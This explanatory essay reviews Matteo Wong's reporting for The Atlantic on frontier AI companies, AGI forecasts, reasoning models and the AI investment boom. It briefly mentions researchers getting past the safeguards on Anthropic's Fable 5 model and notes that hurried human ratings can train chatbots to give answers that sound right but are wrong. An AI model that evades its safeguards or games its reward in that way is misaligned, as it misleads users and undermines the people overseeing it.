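# Matteo Wong's reporting on generative AI and frontier AI companies for The Atlantic

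## Who is Matteo Wong, and what does he cover?

Matteo Wong is a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, an American magazine, where he covers generative AI and the companies that build it. He began covering the subject in 2023 as an associate editor, soon after the chatbot ChatGPT made its developer, OpenAI, famous, and he became a staff writer on AI in May 2024. He still held that post in August 2026, when he appeared in *When AI Models Go Rogue*, a segment of a programme on the New York public-radio station WNYC, to discuss potentially dangerous mistakes by some of the biggest AI companies.

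Generative AI is software trained on large amounts of existing material to produce text, images, code or other content. Frontier AI companies build the most capable models of their time. In Wong's coverage, these are mostly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in many steps before it answers. Companies train these models largely by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, a program rewards the attempts that reach a specified result, such as the right answer to a maths question, and the model gradually comes to favour the kinds of steps that earned the reward. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary a good deal, so two people who disagree about whether AGI is close may mean different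 things by it.

### The articles

Wong's subjects have changed with the industry. In 2023 he wrote about extinction warnings, the low-paid Americans who rate and correct the output of AI systems, and how the business is concentrated in a few firms. From September 2024 he covered reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1. In early 2026 he wrote *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* (2026), which weighs forecasts of an all-powerful AI.

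Alongside the technology he has covered how the companies behave. Wong's *OpenAI Can Stop Pretending* (2025) is about OpenAI's attachment to its nonprofit mission, and Wong's *Anthropic Is at War With Itself* (2026) is a profile of OpenAI's main rival. He returned to the people who warn of catastrophe in Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), and again in August 2026. These are his principal articles on AI up to that month:

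| Date | Title | Co-author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* | none | Warnings of human extinction |
| July 2023 | *America Already Has an AI Underclass* | none | Workers who rate and correct AI output |
| October 2023 | *The Future of AI Is GOMA* | none | Power of Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic |
| February 2024 | *Things Get Strange When AI Starts Training Itself* | none | Models trained with the help of other models |
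| July 2024 | *OpenAI's Search Tool Has Already Made a Mistake* | none | An error in a product demonstration |
| September 2024 | *OpenAI's Big Reset* | none | Launch of o1 |
| October 2024 | *We're Entering Uncharted Territory for Math* | none | Interview with the mathematician Terence Tao |
| December 2024 | *The GPT Era Is Already Ending* | none | The turn to reasoning models |
| January 2025 | *China's DeepSeek Surprise* | none | A Chinese competitor |
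| May 2025 | *OpenAI Can Stop Pretending* | none | OpenAI's nonprofit mission |
| August 2025 | *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* | none | People who warn of catastrophe |
| October 2025 | *Here's How the AI Crash Happens* | Charlie Warzel | Investment and the risk of a bubble |
| January 2026 | *Anthropic Is at War With Itself* | none | Profile of Anthropic |
| February 2026 | *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* | none | Predictions of AGI |
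| August 2026 | *It May Be Time to Panic About AI* | none | Dangerous mistakes at AI companies |

At least five of the fifteen pieces are mainly about OpenAI or one of its models. That matters because OpenAI has been a business partner of The Atlantic since the month Wong became a staff writer there.

### How he works

Most of Wong's longer articles are based on interviews. For his profile of Anthropic, he visited the company's offices and talked to employees, which showed him how they explain the company to themselves. A known weakness of this kind of access is that the company decides whom a visitor meets and when.

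He balances this with interviews with people who have no stake in the firms or who oppose them. For the August 2025 article on doomers, he interviewed Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superhuman AI. Soares told him that he does not put money into a retirement account because he does not expect the world to be around. Tao, whom he interviewed in October 2024, had no product to sell and had tried o1 on mathematics himself.

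Wong also checks the output of AI products. In July 2024 OpenAI published a demonstration of a planned search tool, in which a user asks for music festivals in Boone, North Carolina, in August. Wong contacted the organisers of one festival and found that it would be over, and its box office closed, on the dates the tool gave. Checks like this take little effort and are hard to dispute. They show that a system can fail in a given way, but provide very little evidence of how often it does. They also become outdated quickly, since the company may have replaced the model by the time anyone reads the article.

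Wong mainly reports in some articles and mainly argues in others, though *The Atlantic* does not separate the two sharply and many pieces do both. *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* is an argument, with its thesis in the title and interviews to support it. The conversation with Tao is close to pure reporting. The Anthropic profile is reported at length, but it also passes judgment on the company, which, in the words of the magazine's one-line summary, "can't quite bring itself to slow down". The summary of *OpenAI Can Stop Pretending* similarly describes that company as great at getting what it wants, whatever its nonprofit obligations. A reader can accept what Soares or an Anthropic employee told Wong and still reject his conclusions. Magazine editors also commonly write the headlines and summaries, so the sharpest wording attached to an article may not be Wong's.

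### The agreement with OpenAI

On 29 May 2024, *The Atlantic* and OpenAI announced a partnership. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reports that OpenAI may train its models on the magazine's archived articles and use current ones to answer questions in ChatGPT, with a citation and a link. In return, the magazine's product team gets "privileged access" to OpenAI's technology, partly for an experimental website named Atlantic Labs, according to OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024).

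Nicholas Thompson, the magazine's chief executive and a former editor of *Wired*, gave more of the terms in a podcast interview that July, published as The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI may train on the articles for two years. It must then destroy its copy, and it may not use the articles for later models without a new deal. The interviewer, Nilay Patel, objected that a trained model keeps its value after the contract ends. Thompson answered that OpenAI trains each new model on fresh data, so the magazine would have something to sell again. That protects the magazine's position in the next negotiation, but it does not remove anything from the models OpenAI has already trained.

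Thompson would not name the price, but he said the money was "of course" material to the magazine's revenue in 2024 and 2025, and that nobody should extrapolate it to 2026.

Warzel, Wong's colleague and later co-author, interviewed executives who had negotiated with OpenAI and came away thinking that the company cared more about live access to news sites for its search tools than about training data, according to an extract in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024). If that was true of this agreement, the timely articles on AI that Wong publishes every few weeks are what OpenAI most wanted to license.

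Thompson told The Verge that the deal would not change which stories the staff did in 2024 and 2025. He described editorial work as upstream of everything commercial, and said that publishers had gone wrong with Facebook when they let the platform's wishes influence their choice of stories. In its announcement, The Atlantic (2024) also said that Atlantic Labs would not involve the editorial team and that the magazine does not use AI to create its journalism.

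Damon Beres, the magazine's technology editor, wrote in The Atlantic's *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI*, published on the day of the OpenAI deal, that the editorial staff do not report to Thompson and that corporate partnerships have no influence on stories.

Beres was nonetheless one of the deal's first critics. He compared it to the arrangements publishers had made with Facebook, which paid BuzzFeed and others to make live video and then lost interest. He also asked what it would mean for a journalism company to be complicit if generative AI wrecked the web. Anna Bross, a spokeswoman for the magazine, told him that OpenAI had no permission to reproduce whole articles or long excerpts, and that the partnership let the magazine complain directly to OpenAI about errors.

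A few days earlier, Jessica Lessin, who founded the technology news site The Information, had argued more bluntly in the magazine that publishers that signed such deals were making a "huge mistake" by "absolving AI companies of theft". GZERO Media quoted both phrases from her essay.

The staff also objected, at first to the secrecy. The Atlantic Union, which represents editorial, business and technology employees, called the agreement "opaque" and complained that its members had learned of it largely from outside sources. Later in 2024 the magazine's journalists sent a letter to Thompson and the editor-in-chief, Jeffrey Goldberg. Maggie Harrison Dupré reported in *The Atlantic's Staff Is Furious About Its Deal With OpenAI* that they wrote that ChatGPT was inventing links to partner publications, including their own, and sending readers to other sites' rewrites of their work. They were also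 troubled that OpenAI had demanded reporters' notes in its defence against a copyright suit by *The New York Times*. They asked for a say in how AI would affect their jobs.

Thompson argued for signing partly because a lawsuit would be a gamble. The magazine had considered suing, and its owner, Laurene Powell Jobs, could have afforded it, but Patel, a former copyright lawyer, gave the legal question about even odds. Thompson also thought the deal might help the publishers who did sue. In *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI*, Simon Willison highlighted his argument that a signed licence is evidence that articles have a market price as training material. This matters because courts weighing fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission, consider whether the copying damages a market for the original. According to a newsletter article, *The Atlantic's “Deal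 with the Devil” Carries a Warning for Every Leader*, Thompson would sign again, and would make more such deals sooner.

### What disclosure can show

Since the agreement, Wong's articles about OpenAI have carried a short notice, usually one sentence in parentheses, that *The Atlantic* has a corporate partnership with the company. The notice tells readers about a conflict of interest they might not otherwise know about, so they can read the article more skeptically if they choose. It doesn't include the partnership's terms or the sum involved, and a notice in a published article can't reveal stories that an editor did not assign or lines of inquiry that a writer dropped.

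The published coverage is better evidence, up to a point. *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now* appeared within days of the deal and covered a public letter in which current and former employees said the leading AI companies should not be trusted. Two months after the deal, Wong picked apart the demonstration of OpenAI's search tool, where Thompson hoped the magazine would appear. *OpenAI Can Stop Pretending* followed in 2025, while the deal was still bringing in money. This coverage makes it very unlikely that anyone at *The Atlantic* had forbidden criticism of OpenAI.

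Subtler effects are harder to rule out. Comparing Wong's tone towards OpenAI before and after May 2024, or with his tone towards Anthropic and Google, would not settle the question, because OpenAI's conduct and Wong's job both changed over the same period. The deal could also make coverage of OpenAI harsher, since journalists who resent not being consulted about it have a reason to show their independence.

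By Thompson's account, the training licence would have expired around the end of May 2026 unless the two sides renewed it. For the August 2026 article on panic, it would therefore be more useful to know whether OpenAI was still paying the magazine, and on what terms, than to know only that a partnership exists.

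## What has he made of claims about reasoning and AGI?

Wong tends to ask both whether an AGI forecast is likely to be right and how it helps the company behind it. In *The AI Boom Has an Expiration Date* (October 2024), he collected dates that industry leaders had recently given. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that AGI could arrive by 2030. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might be "a few thousand days" away. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had written that the powerful AI he had in mind could come as early as 2026. Altman's forecast is the least precise, since two thousand days after his post falls in March 2030 and five thousand in June 2038.

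Wong thought that predicted dates for AGI helped the companies with investors. Data centres and electricity cost enormous sums years before revenue could cover them, and a promise of AGI by a certain year gives investors a reason to keep paying. The dates also carry a risk, because anyone can see when a company has missed one, and investors may then lose patience. Fortune (2025) also linked the forecasts to spending, and reported that many researchers saw the claims as marketing.

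The forecasts plausibly help to raise money, but that tells us little about whether the executives believe them, since people can profit from forecasts they believe. The risk has so far been smaller than Wong suggested, because an executive can declare that the deadline has been met. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, left it to others to decide whether the model was AGI but told reporters on a call, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (quoted in Reece, *Reaching AGI*, 2026).

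### Beyond word prediction

*The GPT Era Is Already Ending* (December 2024) is Wong's most detailed article on how the technology works. He wrote it as OpenAI released the full version of o1. Earlier language models learned by predicting the next word across huge amounts of text, and companies improved them mainly by adding more text and more computing power. By late 2024 several news organisations had reported that this was producing smaller improvements. Companies were running short of good text, and their models were already so big that further growth added little capability.

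Mark Chen, then OpenAI's vice president of research, had told Wong that spring that "prediction leads to understanding", because a model has to learn something about plot and character to finish a story well. In September he told Wong that models trained to predict what people had already written had a "core gap". OpenAI's o1 produces its own chains of steps, tries different routes and does better on hard questions when it has more time. Chen said OpenAI did not teach it this "thinking" by imitation.

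Chen would not give the details, which he called a competitive secret. Wong's account of the training therefore relies largely on informed guesses by outside researchers, who thought OpenAI had probably put a model like GPT-4 through trial and error on a great many problems. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compared this to a chess program that plays a million games to learn good strategies. Wong himself compared parrots, which repeat patterns, with rats, which have run so many mazes that they know when to double back. Chen called the comparison "a good first approximation".

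Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of the industry, told Wong that this was "back to a million monkeys typing" until they produce Shakespeare. She meant that a system that makes enough attempts will eventually find a right answer, whether or not it understands anything. Wong agreed that it was a bizarre route to superintelligence, but he thought her objection missed what mattered to OpenAI, which was that it could fit the monkeys' million years of typing into seconds.

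### Fifty submissions or ten thousand

Wong wrote that an o1 model did better than most human participants on a coding test only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 solutions to each problem, while the humans could submit 50.

The difference between 50 and 10,000 submissions matters a great deal. If a program's attempts are independent and one in a thousand is right, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts is right is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 5% with 50 attempts and over 99.99% with 10,000. With 10,000 submissions, the contest's automatic grader also picks out the right answer for the program. With 50, the program has to choose which of its candidates to submit, so the contest also tests how well it chooses.

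OpenAI's post *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (September 2024) gives the full results of the test, which used the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for the world's best school-age programmers with six problems worth 600 points in total. Under the human limit of 50 submissions, a version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile of contestants. It would have averaged 156 if it had picked those submissions at random. With 10,000 submissions and no method of selection, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

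Wong's sentence is therefore only just accurate, and it is misleading because a reader would not guess from it that the model had roughly matched the median olympiad contestant under the contestants' own rules.

Later models did well without exceeding the submission limit. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3, the successor to o1, scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions per problem, well above the gold threshold. It still generated about a thousand candidate solutions for each one before choosing what to submit, which no human could do. In August 2025 an OpenAI system entered the AI track of that year's olympiad under the same time and submission limits as the 330 human contestants, and outscored all but five of them. Bender's analogy explains how a weak model can win with unlimited attempts, but it does not explain these results.

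### Counting letters

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Wong and other users found that it could not reliably count the letter B in "blueberry", draw even remotely accurate maps or do basic arithmetic. He granted that the model appeared able to do new mathematics and to answer difficult medical questions accurately, and he noted that OpenAI had since patched some of the faults.

These failures were real, and pointing them out was a fair reply to a company that had called the model its smartest yet, but they are a poor guide to what else a model can do. Language models take in text as chunks of several letters, so spelling is hard for them even when the question is simple. Wong went further and suggested that the previous year's breakthrough in reasoning "may already be hitting its limits". He had some support from two forecasters he interviewed, who had just pushed back their dates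 for superintelligence. The following year's results in mathematics were strong evidence against his suggestion.

### Chollet's test

Wong's December 2024 article also drew on ARC-AGI, a test that François Chollet, a former Google computer scientist, designed to resist memorisation. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Wong reported that the preview version of o1 had beaten an older model on the test but still struggled. Chollet told him that a model like o1 "is still limited to reapplying what it knows".

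About two weeks later, OpenAI announced o3. It scored 82.8% on the 400 public puzzles for $6,677, and 91.5% with roughly 172 times the computing power (Willison, 2024). If the cost rose in proportion, the second run cost about $1.15 million, for a gain of 8.7 points. Wong had warned of this pattern in o1, where steady gains on a mathematics exam needed exponentially more computing power.

In a comment that Willison (2025) reposted, Chollet said that o3's passing the first version of the test showed it had some "fluid intelligence", his term for the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems, but showed very little about how much. He was harsher in *The Rise of Fluid Intelligence*, a 2025 profile in The Atlantic. He called the notion that OpenAI had practically built AGI "absolutely clown shoes", and said that companies were lazy to base such claims on exams like the LSAT, the American law-school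 entrance test. He wanted to see an AI researcher "akin to Einstein".

For a while the test results supported him. In April 2025, o3 scored about 3% on a harder second version, while typical people averaged 60%. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple video games without instructions. Chollet told Fast Company that models got lost in these games because they relied on memory and had never seen anything similar.

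That explanation no longer fits the best models. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software for connecting a model to the games, and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human. The organisation that runs the test reasonably cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, but that leaves open what result would count as proof.

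### Is AGI too vague to test?

Wong took up this problem in *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* (February 2026), in which he went back to the executives' forecasts. They had moved apart since his article of October 2024:

| Executive | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | AGI by 2030 | AGI perhaps another decade away |
| Altman | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | AGI "kind of went whooshing by" already |
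| Amodei | Powerful AI as early as 2026 | Powerful AI possible by the end of 2026 |

Wong concludes from the executives' own forecasts that their disagreement illustrates "how squishy" the notions of AGI, powerful AI and superintelligence are. He probably exaggerates how much they once agreed, though. He writes that less than two years earlier they had all expected AGI by the late 2020s, but the dates he had collected in 2024 ran from 2026 into the 2030s, and Altman's was for superintelligence rather than AGI.

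Others had made the point about vagueness before him. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argued that definitions of AGI vary to suit whoever is trying to build it. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that work largely on their own and do better than people "at most economically valuable work", while Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no short definition. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes a technical term whose meaning has slipped as it spread. The events of September 2026 fit this description. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and AGI Society pointed out that neither he nor Brockman had given a definition or a test.

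Although "AGI" is a vague term, anyone can choose a definition and test whether a system meets it. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general ability. Google DeepMind's researchers proposed levels of AGI that separate how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them. People will still argue about which definition matters, but they can agree on the test results.

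Astra's results are uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems; 72.6% on a computer-use test; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test for AI agents. The tests differ in difficulty, so the percentages are not directly comparable. They are still more informative than a yes or no on whether Astra is AGI, and in that respect Wong's complaint about the word holds up.

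### What the proofs settled

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

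The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company described the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

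These results are very hard to reconcile with Chollet's remark that such models only reapply what they know, unless "reapply" is broad enough to cover what mathematicians do. The results still build on human work. OpenAI also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues, outside experts who examined the proof, complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which it rests.

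Researchers still disagree about whether the models reason. Quanta Magazine (2026) described an experiment on openly available reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written "thinking steps" had minimal effect on the answers, and deleting half of the steps barely hurt performance. These results are a good reason not to treat a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached an answer. They don't affect whether a proof is correct, because a proof-checking program such as Lean verifies each step of the finished argument. Wong had recognized in 2024 that the two questions were separate when he wrote that OpenAI and its investors did not need the models to understand anything, only to keep improving.

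### What remains in dispute

Wong's best objection in December 2024 was that the method, trial and error, would work only in subjects where there is a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Mathematics and programming provide one, he wrote, but there is no objective rubric for beautiful poetry, persuasive rhetoric or empathy. He added that o1 might even be further from general intelligence than ChatGPT. Delip Rao, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, had told him that o1 was probably more narrowly applicable than ChatGPT.

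The last part has held up poorly, since reasoning models now browse the web, operate computers and do professional work. The rhetoric example has too, because Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. The general point is still open, and the proofs can't settle it, because answers are easiest to check in mathematics.

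Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, nevertheless shortened his forecast for superintelligence, largely because of the mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

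Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a different view the same month in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, whereas Wong suspected in 2025 that progress was running out. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they expect people and organisations to determine how quickly it has effects. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical still in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, calling claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious.

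Patel and the three researchers disagree mostly about how far success in mathematics carries over to other work. Both sides take the automation of AI research seriously, but it is hard to judge because only part of the work can be scored. Trial and error should work much as it does in mathematics for tasks with a score, such as improving how well a new model predicts text, but there is no such score for choosing which idea deserves a year of work. If AI becomes good at that too, little of the objection Wong raised in 2024 will still hold.

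## How has he reported the companies' strategies and finances?

In *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*, published on 28 January 2026, Wong argues that Anthropic keeps working towards the technology it warns is dangerous. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, partly out of concern about safety. Two days before the profile, Amodei published a long essay on the risks of powerful AI. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and Google to sell its Claude models, and each new version is a step towards the AI the essay describes.

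Much of Wong's evidence comes from people who work at Anthropic. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher, told him that things were moving uncomfortably fast. Wong also discussed slowing down with Joshua Batson, who studies what happens inside the models, and with Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. Wong argues that such worries are common inside the company but have not made it slow down.

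That does not make the staff hypocrites. Someone can believe that every company should slow down and also that one company stopping alone would do little good, since its rivals would reach the same point a few months later. But it does mean that their unease is very weak evidence of what Anthropic will do. A better test is whether the company acts to make a joint slowdown more likely, even when that costs it money.

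Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who has long led its policy work, compared AI to factories to explain to Wong why it needs regulation. The usual argument for regulating factories applies fairly well to AI. Smoke harms the neighbours, and an owner who pays for filters loses business to one who doesn't, so good intentions are not enough. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because an inspector can measure smoke, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is.

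Wong also brings up investment from the Gulf states. In a memo to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025, Amodei wrote that taking money from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates would probably enrich dictators. He disliked this, but thought Anthropic needed the capital to stay at the frontier. The profile also covers Amodei's idea of a pause in 2027. He thought powerful AI might be possible by the end of 2026, so a pause in 2027 could come after the systems that most worried him already existed. It might still be useful then, because researchers could study an actual system before anyone built a stronger one.

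Wong does give Anthropic credit, calling it the industry's superego and describing a company that frets over nearly every decision while its rivals work on advertising. Anthropic answers the charge of contradiction with what Amodei calls the "race to the top", the theory that a company that shows how to build AI responsibly puts pressure on the others to do the same. Amodei restated the theory in an October 2026 reply to a critic, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted in full. He said he had learned repeatedly that the pressure works far better when the company applying it is at the frontier.

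### Anthropic since the profile

The critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, updates Wong's case with his list. It includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. It also includes the third version of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied that the company needed that flexibility. He called some of the other items ordinary business and agreed that three, including the bill, could have been handled better.

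He also gave his own list of things Anthropic had done that were good for safety and cost it money. The company backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular. It put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed the release of its Mythos model and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, accepts that these steps came at a substantial cost.

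The sacrifices on Amodei's list are real, but they affect what Anthropic sells, to whom and under what laws. None of them slowed the company's own research, which is what Wong asked about. The change to the safety policy is stronger evidence on that question than anything on the list, and it supports Wong.

The best evidence on the other side is about pacing the whole industry. Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that in July 2026 Anthropic joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in a petition urging the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. In October the company made a bigger commitment than signing a petition when it gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it cannot veto their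 reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. METR also said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be a good reason, but readers have to take METR's word for what the redacted evidence shows.

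On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It based this on "what we expect from future models" rather than what it had observed in current ones. Its shares began trading nine days later. The company raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June and the most in any initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

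Within two weeks, Anthropic had told investors that it expected AI to speed up AI research dramatically and had raised a record sum to continue. These events illustrate Wong's point very well. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit, so going public does not oblige it to race, but it does add many thousands of shareholders who expect growth.

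### "AI superpowers"

Wong wrote about the power of AI companies in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The Atlantic reported that the company judged a public release too dangerous and gave the model only to a consortium that included Apple, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, so that they could repair their own software.

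Wong (2026), in *Claude Mythos Is Everyone’s Problem*, argued that a private company now had a hacking ability normally limited to elite units backed by a few states, such as China, Russia and the United States. He wrote that AI companies could also conduct mass surveillance, influence military operations and cause huge swings in financial and labour markets, or would soon be able to. He called them "the AI superpowers" and wrote, "In theory, nothing governs these companies other than their own morals and their investors".

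At the time, most of the evidence for what Mythos could do came from Anthropic, which had an interest in impressing customers. Later work suggests that the company was not exaggerating. In July 2026 the model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic described the attack in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*.

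The claim that nothing governs the companies has held up worse. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in February, after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. During that dispute the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, considered using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make the company share its technology. *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, which Wong wrote with Shroff later in April, usefully corrects the Mythos article by covering this threat, along with the board appointments, military contracts and officials inside AI labs that amount to "soft nationalization".

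On 12 June, the government quickly imposed export restrictions after Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's new Fable 5 model. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user of Fable 5 and the stronger Mythos 5, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Both models were offline for nearly three weeks.

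A company that can lose its best products in a day is not a superpower like a state. It has no army or courts, and a government that has both can reach its data centres and staff. But the episode also supports part of Wong's complaint, because the US government was improvising. Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026).

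The government also needs the companies. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that by May, three months after the blacklisting, the White House was moving back towards Anthropic because its models were too powerful to ignore. Full nationalisation looks very unlikely, partly because the constitution requires the government to pay for private property it seizes, and Anthropic alone would cost well over a trillion dollars after the share offering.

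Wong's argument is stronger when applied to countries other than the United States. Their governments had no comparable way to switch Mythos off, or to get their own banks and hospitals into the consortium that received it early. Anthropic had real power in deciding who could repair their software first, and it used that power without asking any of those governments.

He had worried about this kind of concentration since *The Future of AI Is GOMA* (October 2023). GOMA stands for Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. The article has held up well as a forecast of which companies would lead. Three years later, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make the strongest public models, and Microsoft was in the Mythos consortium.

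### Labour and electricity

In *America Already Has an AI Underclass* (July 2023), Wong wrote about contractors who rate search results and chatbot answers for technology companies. They told him that they were underpaid and had too little time to check what they were rating. Companies use the ratings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward when the chatbot is trained. Hurried ratings can therefore train a chatbot to give answers that sound right but are wrong. The article shows that these products depend on human labor as well as computing power.

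The Atlantic has also reported on the data centres' demand for electricity. An analyst at the International Energy Agency expects American data centres to use more electricity by 2030 than all the country's heavy industry, with about half of the demand coming from centres equipped for generative AI. Altman has said the power should come from natural gas in the short term. Spending on this scale makes sense only if the products earn a great deal of money.

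### Two ways for the boom to end badly

Wong and Charlie Warzel took up that problem in *Here's How the AI Crash Happens* (October 2025). An AI bubble exists when investment in AI exceeds what the technology will earn. The companies had borrowed and spent on the assumption that future revenue would be enormous, and the promised dates for AGI helped them keep raising money. If AI turns out to be less useful than investors hope, the data centres will not pay for themselves, lenders will lose money and share prices will fall. Because so much of the American economy depended on the boom, a crash would also hurt people who had never invested in AI.

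AI could also cause unemployment and political upheaval if it does what its makers promise, because companies could replace large numbers of workers even as investors profit. Wong and Warzel described the country as being in "a sort of benevolent hostage situation".

At the time there was decent evidence for the pessimistic view of the technology. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) cites MIT researchers who found that 95% of companies got no return from their trials of generative AI, though early trials are a poor guide to a technology that is improving quickly. It also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add only 1.1% to 1.6% to GDP over ten years, but he made that estimate in 2024, before reasoning models were in wide use.

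NextDraft's *Crash and Learn?* quotes the article's claim that AI-related spending was contributing more to American GDP growth than all consumer spending, and that by another calculation it accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. The 92% comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, and covers investment in information-processing equipment and software, including much that has little to do with AI, such as office laptops and payroll programs. Much of the equipment is also imported, and since imports are subtracted from GDP, the net contribution was smaller. Furman cautioned that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

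The comparison with consumers is also easy to misread, because it concerns growth rather than size. If consumer spending is 68% of the economy and grows by 1%, it adds 0.68 percentage points to GDP growth. A category that is 4% of the economy adds one point if it grows by 25%. The economy relied heavily on technology investment in early 2025, but the claim that "AI accounted for 92% of growth" is too strong.

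The stock-market figures are more worrying. Since the launch of ChatGPT, technology companies had grown from 22% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to about a third, while their share of its profits had hardly changed. Investors were betting on future profits. If the profit share was constant, they were paying about 75% more for a dollar of technology profit, relative to a dollar of other companies' profit, than in late 2022.

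OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and had a net loss of $13.5 billion, according to accounts that The Information obtained. A large part of that loss came from an accounting revaluation rather than spending, so the net loss makes the business look worse than it was.

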